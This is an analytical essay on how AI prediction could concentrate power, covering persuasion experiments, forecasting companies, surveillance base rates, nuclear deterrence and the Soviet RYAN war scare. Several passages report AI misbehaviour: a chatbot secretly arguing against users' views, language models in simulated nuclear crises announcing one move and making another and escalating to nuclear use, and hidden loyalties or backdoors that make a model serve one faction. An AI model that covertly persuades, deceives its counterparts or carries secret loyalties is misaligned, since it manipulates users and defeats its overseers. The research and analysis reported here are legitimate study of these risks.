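In bargaining, the most useful thing to predict is the worst deal the other side would accept. Suppose countries A and B are negotiating how to share $100 million a year from a gas field. A knows only that B's minimum share is between $20 million and $60 million, with every figure equally likely. A makes a single offer, and if B refuses, neither gets anything. A's best offer is $60 million, which B always accepts, leaving A with $40 million. If A had a system that predicted B's minimum exactly, A would offer that amount, which averages $40 million, and keep an average of $60 million,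 so the prediction would shift an average of $20 million a year from B to A.

B can protect itself by committing in advance to reject low offers, and the commitment works better the more accurately A predicts B. If B's parliament passes a law against accepting less than $50 million, and A's system correctly predicts that the government will obey, A has to offer $50 million.

A forecast that one side would lose a war could in principle prevent the war, but only if that side believes it. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman explained why this is difficult when one side is well ahead in AI. A warning from the leader would look much like a bluff, because the other side can't check the leader's system for itself. The leader may refuse to hand the system over for inspection, because the system gives it its bargaining strength.

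### Persuasion by conversation

An owner who can predict which arguments will change people's minds can persuade them instead of having to beat them in a market or a negotiation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this, in which 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political issues, producing 76,977 responses. On average, a conversation moved people's agreement with a statement by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had no such conversation. For one of the models, about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

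Tailoring the model's replies to the person hardly made them more persuasive. The researchers tried giving the model the person's views, training it on people's views and backgrounds, and choosing its replies using such data. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and never more than 1. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points over only telling it to be persuasive. The model's claims were often inaccurate, including about 30% of those made with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

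In one part of the study, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive. It added only 0.6 points for the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice.

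Other studies disagree about whether tailoring a message to its audience makes it more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) mentions one in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, and other large studies in which tailored messages did little better than a strong general one. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right, a government with a detailed file on every citizen would be only slightly more persuasive than a campaign with no files but plenty of facts.

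Chatbots can also influence how people intend to vote. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* reports larger effects than those usually found for video advertisements, in experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. But the participants had agreed to take part and knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025).

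A company that controls a popular chatbot could try to influence its users without telling them. To test how well this would work, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). After 3,160 Americans had used it for a month, the researchers randomly assigned some of them to spend eight weeks with a version that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening. Others used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

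| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Four in ten people in the hidden group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings for it. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than those who had fewer, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

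Users in the hidden group were more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would probably lose more of them, and outsiders could detect the attempt by asking the chatbot the same questions every week and comparing the answers.

Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, so the effect would probably be even smaller on abortion or a presidential election. But they gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, which a determined company might do. They also note that even a small effect could decide a close election. Secret mass persuasion therefore looks much harder than the survey experiments suggest, but the result does not rule it out.

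### Rehearsing on a simulated audience

Someone who wants to persuade the public can also try thousands of messages on synthetic respondents first and use only the best. How well this works depends on what the model has learned from. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used old randomised tests from the website Upworthy, which had shown different headlines for the same article to different readers. They asked several models which of two headlines got more clicks:

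| Model | Picked the winning headline |
|---|---|
| Small open-weight model, simply asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, simply asked | 72.1% |
| The same small model, trained on records of clicks | 86.5% |

The untrained small model favoured headlines that asked a question, which got fewer clicks. An even smaller model beat every leading model once it had trained on the clicks. Jung and An both work for the company Sigmine, and their headlines date from 2013 to 2015, but the tests were randomised and the final ones came from a later period than the training data. But no model that saw only the text could do much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video.

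Clicking on a headline is also very different from changing one's mind. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested whether a language model could make people more receptive to news across party lines. The researchers then repeated the study with 176 synthetic Republicans, each matched to a real participant on age, gender, race, trust in the media and several other traits. The method worked on real people, but less well than the simulation predicted.

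Overestimates like this get worse when the owner tests many messages in the simulation and keeps the one that scores highest. Suppose the real effects of 1,000 messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the simulation adds random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The top-scoring message will look about 7.2 points better than average, but its real advantage will typically be about 1.4 points, so most of the apparent gain is error. The real gain is still good value for the cost of the computing, and a campaign can do better by then testing its ten highest-scoring messages on real people.

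### What an owner can keep to itself

The Upworthy results suggest that private data may be the most durable advantage. A small model with the right records beat much more capable models that lacked them, so rivals could not catch up just by buying a better model. Upworthy's records are public, but a large social network or a tax office keeps its records private. Organizations like these can also keep learning from their predictions, because they can often check a prediction about their users the same day.

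Companies that forecast world events have found a partial substitute for this feedback. FutureSearch gives a model a months-old snapshot of the internet and asks it about events that have happened since. This works only if the model's training data end before those events. In the interview The Transcript Desk published, Schwarz said his company could test a new Claude model this way within 24 hours of its release, while others waited weeks or months for live results. Nobody outside a platform can test predictions about its users this way.

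Computing power looks like a weaker barrier. One FutureSearch forecast cost $8 in July. At that price, a million forecasts would cost $8 million, which many companies and every medium-sized state could afford. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Knowledge of such training methods is easier to keep secret than a data centre.

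The owner of a prediction system could hide its advantage for a long time. Schwarz describes a hedge fund that tried to judge within 300 seconds whether breaking news would make the price of Bitcoin more volatile. If that worked, he thinks, nobody watching the price would notice. But anyone who trades on a secret forecast reveals part of it, because buying a contract pushes its price towards the buyer's estimate. An owner who wants to keep a forecast completely secret has to give up the profit from trading on it or use it some other way.

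The developers of the most capable models could also keep them to themselves. Most specialised forecasters are programs built around someone else's model, so a forecasting start-up would fall behind if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped selling access to its best model. Schwarz expects the model developers to matter most in the end. He has signed confidentiality agreements with several of them and would not say how they use forecasting.

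### How quickly others catch up

Start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen lead for now, but Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects the big AI companies to copy their methods easily. In July he estimated that ordinary models were 9–12 months behind the specialised systems. By November he put the gap at about six months and expected ordinary models to match the top human forecasters by the end of the year. At the recent rate of improvement, AI systems gain about five points on Metaculus's scale in six months, which is roughly how far he thought the best of them trailed the top professionals in July. These are one well-informed writer's estimates, but they suggest that the owner of a leading system would have to use its lead quickly.

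Open-weight models make persuasive AI available to more people. When Hackenburg and colleagues applied their method for choosing replies to a model small enough to run on a laptop, the model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. In a test by Velez and colleagues, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 changed people's views by 0.56 standard deviations in one conversation, compared with 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5.

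Public prediction markets also give everyone free, decent forecasts on the questions they cover. An opposition organiser can look up the odds for the next election, but not their own odds of being arrested on a given day.

Some governments openly use predictive systems. Singapore's civil servants test announcements on Echo's synthetic respondents, and the US National Hurricane Center uses Google DeepMind's cyclone forecasts. Neither gives its user much power over anyone. Alexander guesses that defence analysts will soon cite AI forecasts to promote the fighter jets they favour. An intelligence agency with a much better system would have good reason to hide it, so official documents don't reliably show who is ahead.

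### Shulman's case for trusted advisers

Shulman thinks AI forecasting could greatly improve government if people had good reason to trust it. His main example is COVID-19, which he estimates did more than $10 trillion of damage. If a pandemic on that scale has a 1% chance of starting in any year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, so spending tens of billions a year on prevention would have been cheap. Experts knew another pandemic was likely, but governments spent far less.

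He goes through the pandemic asking what a trusted adviser would have changed at each step. Local officials in Wuhan might have reported the outbreak sooner, because following the adviser would have protected them from blame. In the United States, the adviser could have warned the White House that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was delaying testing by insisting on its own faulty test. It could also have told President Trump which delays were holding up a vaccine and how much they were hurting his chances of re-election. Even a leader who cared only about staying popular would have had reason to follow this advice.

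Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, that people often distrust good evidence, and that politics is a struggle for power as well as a search for answers. An opposition party, for example, could ask its own adviser how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman replied that some people already forecast political events better than others, so there is something to learn. He said leaders would listen to a system that their own allies had built or checked, even if the public didn't. He thinks sabotage works mainly because voters blame the wrong people. In his view, even if only 5% of voters took honest advice about who was responsible, they could swing an election.

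The hardest part is giving people reason to trust the models. Shulman proposes that rival parties and countries each train a model to predict events accurately, then use tools that examine its internal workings to find out what it actually predicts. If all the models gave the same answer, people would have good reason to believe it, as they do with the age of the dinosaurs, on which scientists of every religion agree. But he admits that nobody can yet reliably rule out a hidden password that makes a model serve another side. The models could also agree because they all learned the same mistake from the same data.

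Astral Codex Ten is less hopeful that people will listen. Many policies survive with almost no expert support, and it isn't clear why one more expert would change that. People already have capable AI models on their phones and still repeat claims that a quick check would refute. Shulman's argument is strongest where a leader wants a result and doesn't know how to get it, and weaker where the leader already knows a policy is bad but has other reasons for keeping it.

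### Costs of wider access

The obvious remedy for a monopoly on good forecasts is to give more people access to them. If a political organiser's supporters could run their own simulations, the government would lose its advantage in foresight, but it would still control the police. Sharing a forecast of a pandemic or a hurricane makes nearly everyone better off. When two sides are in conflict, both may spend money on forecasting only to cancel out the advantage.

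Access also helps people who want to do harm. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that extremists or hostile governments could make small open-weight models persuasive without the safeguards of a commercial product. Shulman worries particularly about dictatorships, where cheap AI labour could produce far more convincing propaganda than human writers do now. A company can refuse to sell access to North Korea, but it can't take back a model's weights once it has published them.

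An owner could stop short of full release by selling forecasts while keeping the weights, letting auditors from several parties inspect the system, or publishing its forecasts on matters of public interest. Each option would reduce the owner's advantage less than full release would, and the owner could still cut others off or keep the best answers. Full release makes most sense for systems that forecast world events, because they are hard to use against any one person. The case is much weaker for a model trained on people's private messages, because release would expose them to everyone instead of to one owner.

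### What would show a lasting monopoly

High profits alone would not prove that one owner could predict better than everyone else. Someone who wins 55% of even-money bets must place about 400 before their record is two standard errors above chance. If 1,000 traders had no skill, about 23 would do that well by luck, and those are the ones people would hear about. Profits would be better evidence if they came from many unrelated markets, lasted for years after rivals had bought similar tools, and did not depend on speed or inside information.

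Changes in the industry might be easier to see. A monopoly would look more likely if start-ups disappeared from the top of forecasting contests, if ordinary models stopped catching up with the best specialised ones, or if developers began keeping their strongest models to themselves for years at a time. It would also look more likely if well-funded rivals with the same models still could not match an owner's forecasts, which would suggest that private data made the difference.

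An owner could prove its lead without revealing its forecasts early. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each forecast, then release the forecasts after the events so that anyone could check they had not changed. The owners with the most to hide are unlikely to volunteer, but a regulator could require the largest developers to submit sealed forecasts on the same few hundred questions every quarter and compare them with the best public ones. This test would show how long a lead in ordinary forecasting lasts, but it would miss a security ministry that did not take part and whose advantage was in predicting its own citizens' behavior.

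## How power from prediction could become a catastrophe

An advantage in prediction could lead to catastrophe through permanent rule by a small group, a war between nuclear powers, or early access to a dangerous technology. Each outcome also depends on force, surveillance, automation or persuasion, and sometimes prediction contributes very little.

### Rule that nobody can end

The usual argument that AI could cause lock-in begins with labour. Rulers have always needed other people to fight, collect taxes and run offices, and those people can refuse. As 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI systems did this kind of work, a small group could carry out a huge project without convincing a workforce that it was acceptable.

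Power from prediction could turn into political power in several ways. An official might have military AI systems trained to obey one person instead of the law, or a company might build a secret loyalty into systems it supplies to the army. AI companies might come to provide most of a government's tax revenue, giving it less reason to care about voters. 80,000 Hours also worries that powerful people could use AI to stop everyone else from understanding what was happening and organising against it. The research group Forethought gives a similar account in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, emphasising systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

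80,000 Hours argues that such rule might never end, because strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did the work and the fighting. After a ruler died, AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals, and if one state dominated the world, no foreign enemy could overthrow it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a government could watch its whole population without enlisting millions of citizens to help. It would then have fewer insiders who might change sides.

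These reasons all assume very advanced automation, and 80,000 Hours accepts that power may stay distributed. The leading developer might never get far ahead. Laws might spread the gains, and would-be dictators might not trust their AI systems to obey. Most people who are powerful today would lose from a takeover and would resist it. Even a group that seized the world's most powerful government would not yet control every important decision about the future.

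80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a story that does involve forecasts. In the 2030s, an American president proposes blocking a merger between two AI companies. Economic models running on one company's systems predict that without the merger, China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse, and the proposal fails. The forecast works because people believe it and would work just as well if it were false, so the power in this story is closer to persuasion than to foresight.

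Accurate prediction matters more to a regime that still depends on people than to one with a loyal robot army, which could crush an uprising it hadn't foreseen. If human soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd of 100,000, the ruler needs to stop the crowd from forming. In Granovetter's example, detaining one person would have been enough. Prediction can therefore replace some force, and it would probably be most valuable before full automation, while people could still refuse the regime's orders.

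### The arithmetic of predicting dissent

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are plotting against the government. The security ministry has a test that flags 99% of plotters (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the people flagged are plotters. In general,

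P(plotter | flagged) = s × b / [s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)]

where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and b is the share of plotters in the population, called the base rate. Here b is only 0.0001, so a small error rate among the innocent produces far more flags than a high success rate among the guilty. For half the flagged people to be plotters, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

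A second test of the same accuracy would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Running it on everyone the first test flagged would leave about 980 plotters and 1,000 innocent people still flagged. But both tests would probably use data on the same messages, friendships and movements, and so make many of the same mistakes.

An accuracy of 99% is also a generous assumption, given how badly the Dutch researchers' models predicted births. If the ministry correctly flagged 80% of plotters and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, it would flag 800 plotters and about 500,000 other people.

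If police arrested everyone flagged by the 99% test, about 99 in 100 of those arrested would be innocent. No fair court could convict someone on such evidence, and even questioning all these people would be a serious intrusion. But a regime willing to punish innocent people might consider this a success, because detaining 1% of the population would remove 99% of the plotters. The arrests could also deter plotting, because joining a plot would raise a person's chance of arrest from 1% to 99%.

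But the arrests could create new opponents. If one in a hundred wrongful arrests turned a friend or relative into a plotter, about 1,000 new plotters would replace the ones the ministry had removed. Predicting this reaction requires a causal forecast, which the test doesn't provide. The ten plotters the test missed might also be the most dangerous, such as officers in the palace guard who know what the ministry looks for.

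The ministry would also struggle to learn from its mistakes. A prisoner who would never have rebelled has no chance to prove it, so the absence of a rebellion makes the system look accurate. A regime could avoid some of these problems by using milder measures, such as reading flagged people's messages, refusing them promotion or delaying their passports. Many victims would never find out why, and each false alarm would do the regime little harm. This is probably a more realistic use of an inaccurate test than mass arrest, and it could go on for years without provoking a revolt.

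### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. For example, they could use software to help analyse an intercepted plan for an attack, but they could not use the ministry's test to score every citizen's criminal risk from a profile.

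The word "solely" leaves room for dispute about how much evidence or human judgement is enough to take a system outside the ban. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, such as which streets are likely to have burglaries. More importantly for lock-in, the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and a government would probably describe a search for coup plotters as national security.

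Courts and cities have also set limits. In 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police search for possible future crimes by automatically analysing stored data, because it found that the laws allowed this too easily. Santa Cruz, in California, banned predictive policing in 2020.

Such rules can prevent a state from building the databases and habits that a future autocrat would find useful, but they offer little protection once a regime controls the courts. Anyone who argues that a regime could lock in its power therefore has to explain how it would free itself from the courts' constraints, as well as how it would identify its opponents.

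### Why nuclear deterrence depends on doubt

A state with a second-strike capability can deter a nuclear attack because enough of its weapons would survive to devastate the attacker. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discuss whether AI could undermine that capability. An attacker could try to find and destroy every weapon, cut the links between leaders and their forces, or shoot down the missiles fired in reply. Prediction is most directly relevant to the first of these.

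*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the gain that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. The table leaves out I to show the effect of π alone:

| Chance that the strike succeeds | Gain needed, as a share of D |
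|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

A better system could therefore make an attack tempting for a much smaller gain. The formula models war as a bet and leaves out moral restraint, but it shows why confidence can be dangerous even when neither side has become more hostile.

High confidence in a disarming first strike would be very hard to justify. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the threat seriously, but lists several things an attacker must do at once: prevent the enemy from launching on warning, destroy all the submarines within minutes, and find the mobile launchers. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 110 targets, its chance of destroying them all would be 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33%. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each target.

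Finding a weapon depends mostly on sensors and intelligence, but hitting a moving one also requires a forecast of where it will be. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and a launcher can drive at 60 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. A model of the roads and the crew's habits would narrow the search, though the crew could counter this by choosing routes at random. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes the general point that mobile launchers can move while the attacker relays their positions and launches its weapons.

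Submarines are even harder targets. Winter-Levy says one can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be disastrous. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and an attacker can't rehearse against the real forces to find out whether it would be fooled. *Strategic Counterfactual Modeling of Deep-Target Airstrike Systems via Intervention-Aware Spatio-Causal Graph Networks (2025)* proposes a simulator for choosing the timing and method of strikes, and recommends it for modelling nuclear deterrence. A leader who relied on such a simulator couldn't test its predictions against the real forces either.

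Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's report that it had found all of China's nuclear weapons. Suppose the system reports a 99.9% chance of success, but the president thinks there is a 5% chance that it has mistaken decoys for real weapons, which would make the strike fail. The overall chance of success falls to about 95%, and the gain would have to be more than fifty times larger to justify an attack.

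Experts disagree about whether an attacker needs near-certainty. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long given more weight to limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An imperfect prediction system could affect the decisions of leaders who take that view. But a country able to launch a first strike may choose not to. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and did not launch a first strike against it.

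### Fear, false warnings and better information

Even if deterrence survives, it could become more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if states fear losing their weapons to a surprise attack, they will move towards hair-trigger alert and be more likely to treat ambiguous signs as the start of one. Winter-Levy adds that they may drive mobile launchers faster or let junior commanders authorise a launch, both of which make accidents more likely. A state that wrongly believes a rival's system can find its submarines has the same reason to take these risks as one whose submarines really can be found.

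Horowitz expects states confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be more cautious about using AI in their nuclear forces, and thinks vulnerable powers such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted. One country's lead in prediction could therefore push another to automate decisions it would otherwise leave to people.

Better prediction can also prevent a war. Horowitz argues that recognizing missile launches faster would give leaders more time to think and to identify false warnings. A reliable forecast of the enemy's response could also make an overconfident leader less likely to attack, for example one who thinks the chance of retaliation is 10% when it is 90%. But the same system could encourage an attack if it predicted, rightly or wrongly, that the enemy would soon lose its ability to retaliate.

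### Language models in nuclear crises

Language models have already shown how a predictor with a good record can misjudge its opponent in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated games. On each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action that could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which counted as 1,000 points on Payne's scale.

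In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's move by an average of only 85 points. But opponents sometimes behaved very differently when they were losing and a deadline was near. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened. On the last turn, Gemini cited this record and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, and one of the simulation's random accidents then turned it into all-out war.

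Payne found that each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. The results come from older models in a game where nobody could die, so they don't show how often a real leader would use nuclear weapons. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate. The failed predictions are more relevant, because a real adversary can also abandon a long habit when it has nothing left to lose.

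*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) separately tested eight models as advisers, using 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. The test put real countries in the leading role and repeated every question five times, shuffling the possible answers each time. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8–23% of their answers. The great majority of these were threats, and the highest rate of nuclear use was 1.9%.

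All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, so an official who asked the same question twice might get different advice. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, although Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that giving different states different advice may make strategic sense. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures the models' tendencies, not their skill at forecasting. But a planner who used a model to play an enemy leader would face a similar problem, because the leader could back down in one run and threaten a nuclear strike in the next.

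Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Human control prevents a model from launching a weapon itself, but a person can still start a war because of a bad forecast.

### Technology from a predicted future

A very powerful predictive model might give its owner knowledge that nobody else has yet. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical language model that predicts what people would write in many possible situations. A user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the report the researcher would publish a year later. To predict the report accurately, the model would have to predict the project's findings.

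The paper is mainly about how to use such models safely, for example to speed up research on AI safety. In a short discussion of misuse, it warns that a government could try to get weapons technology by asking a model to predict a world where researchers had already developed it. The government might justify this as a way to get the technology before its enemies. Terrorists could try something similar. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want strong security around the models and even around knowledge of what the models can do, because news that something is possible encourages others to attempt it.

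The argument depends on several uncertain assumptions. One is that the model works by predicting the world. Hubinger and colleagues list other possible accounts of what language models do, including that they apply a loose collection of rules of thumb. They also say it is highly uncertain whether a model remains a predictor after further training, such as training on human feedback. And they leave open whether a language model given a future date produces a prediction of that future or just fiction about it.

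Even a model that tried to predict the future might not do it accurately enough. A plausible technical report is much easier to produce than a design that works, and nobody has run the experiments described in a report from an imaginary laboratory. If the model did predict a discovery correctly, most of the danger would come from its ability to do science, since Popper's argument implies that it would in effect have made the discovery itself. A government with such a model might find it easier to ask directly for a new design than for a prediction of somebody else's.

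Restricting access would make misuse by terrorists less likely, but the few governments or companies with access could still misuse the model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same conflict for AI in general, since efforts to keep dangerous systems in trusted hands could help a small group entrench itself. Their ideal is control by a democratically accountable body, with no more surveillance than necessary. That would reduce both risks if the body stayed accountable, but anyone worried about lock-in can't assume that it would.

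### Several lesser harms at once

A catastrophe could come from several harms combined rather than from one decisive act. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could cause multiple harms that interact to do much more damage than they would separately, enough in total to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The argument starts from a world where no single actor dominates, so it does not depend on one owner having a decisive lead.

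The harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment, accidents and a growing concentration of wealth. Prediction contributes to them mainly through surveillance. Bales mentions that AI can infer facts about people's mental health from their social media posts, which gives companies and governments a reason to collect more data. Governments can also use surveillance to identify protesters.

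These harms could weaken a society's ability to respond to other problems. Inequality might cause unrest, repeated emergencies might exhaust public services, and disinformation might make it harder to agree on what was wrong. Rich people might protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to fix the problems. Bales thinks this could lead to an extreme concentration of power, or to people gradually handing decisions to AI systems they could no longer control. A weakened society would also find it harder to resist AI systems that tried to seize power.

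A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of these interactions. Suppose each round of harm causes another round that is r times as large. If r is less than 1, the total is

first round × 1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the interactions double the original harm. At 0.9, they multiply it by ten, and at 1 or more, the harm grows without limit. New laws, emergency spending or a change of government could reduce r, so the outcome depends on whether people correct the problem quickly enough.

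Bales calls the routes to catastrophe speculative and does not claim that they are more likely than not. He also sets aside most of AI's benefits to explore how things could go badly wrong. That is a reasonable way to find dangers, but it can't show how probable they are. Bales notes that serious AI accidents might encourage careful regulation, and that a crisis might make people more wary of an AI takeover, though he doubts that this would leave society better off overall.

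Even if the harms would interact, a sceptic can ask why nobody would stop them, and Sienicki and Sienicki require evidence on this point. Bales suggests that the people with most power might benefit from the situation, and that any group that gave up AI might lose to competitors that kept it. But voters can replace leaders, and competitors can agree to common rules when all of them are losing. Bales uses COVID-19 to illustrate how an emergency can consume a government's resources and leave hospitals with little spare capacity. The pandemic did both in Britain, but it did not permanently destroy the country's ability to respond to other problems. A polycrisis would end in permanent catastrophe only if new harms kept arriving faster than institutions could recover, or destroyed the institutions needed to repair the damage.

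## When a trusted system is wrong

A prediction system can also contribute to a catastrophe if people rely on it when it is wrong. In 1981 the Soviet Union began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, although no such attack was coming. The programme, called RYAN, combined a computer model with reports from spies. Historians still disagree about how far Soviet leaders believed the results.

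### A model of Soviet weakness

The KGB, the Soviet security service, built the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The most detailed account is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that stayed secret until 2015. About 200 KGB employees fed the model data on 40,000 weighted elements. These reportedly covered the military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War.

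The KGB wanted the model to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. The model measured Soviet power on a scale that fixed American power at 100. The experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, comfortable at 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45.

A score of 45 at best measured relative strength, and it did not give the probability of an American attack. The analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively superior. Data on Soviet budgets or currency reserves could not have shown that this assumption was wrong.

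The model may even have been right about the trend. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) describes a computer-based KGB estimate from early 1981 that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, and the country collapsed ten years later. People can therefore come to trust a system because it was right about one question, and then be misled when they use it to answer another.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. But the board could not establish how much the model influenced the Politburo, which ran the country, and found no link between the model and any military plan.

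### How the demand for signs produced them

The second part of RYAN was a list of things for spies to watch. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, said the agency's main objective was now "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". Instructions sent to the KGB's London station in February 1983 included checking how much blood was in blood banks and watching the heads of churches and banks. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) describes a later catalogue of 292 indicators. Some concerned activity around official buildings in Washington, including the White House car park. Others, such as the large-scale slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet side would itself have prepared for war.

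Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. In London, none of the political officers working on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The officers still forwarded whatever they could find. One report concerned a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting. Another, about a cruise missile exercise, came from a British newspaper but reached Moscow as an urgent cable "of strategic importance". The reports made Moscow more worried, so it demanded more of them.

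A simple formula shows what went wrong:

odds of an attack after a report = odds before × P(report | attack) / P(report | no attack)

Blood drives are common in peacetime. If officers report every one they read about, such a report is almost as likely when no attack is coming as when one is. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the report should hardly change the estimated odds of an attack.

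Counting the same evidence repeatedly does more damage. Suppose a newspaper story is twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming, and ten KGB stations report it to Moscow. An analyst who starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack and counts the story once should raise the chance to 2 in 10,000. If the analyst mistakes the ten reports for independent evidence, the odds double ten times and the chance rises to about 9%. The stations usually left out their specific sources, which would have made this mistake easy.

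Fischer, writing in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, found no sign that the KGB had ranked or weighted the 292 indicators, or that anyone had decided how many should count as a warning. East Germany's intelligence service added more observers but little independent judgment, because the KGB insisted that the East German list of indicators conform strictly to its own. The East German spy chief, Markus Wolf, asked for constant checks on whether a supposed crisis was real, but the monthly reports continued until at least April 1989, long after relations with the United States had improved.

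### How close the war scare came to war

In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that Soviet forces reacted in ways previously seen only in real crises. They moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them. They also suspended all flights for a week, except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The Board believed that some units were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack, and that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger". But it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge, and American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

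In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) argues that there was no near miss. In his account, RYAN was still a small research and development project in 1983. Most of the evidence that Able Archer almost caused a war comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, and later authors largely repeat his story. Soviet officials do not mention the exercise in their memoirs, though they describe the shooting down of a Korean airliner two months earlier as a grave danger. Miles also notes that historians who use Eastern European archives tend to reach less alarming conclusions than those who rely on Western ones.

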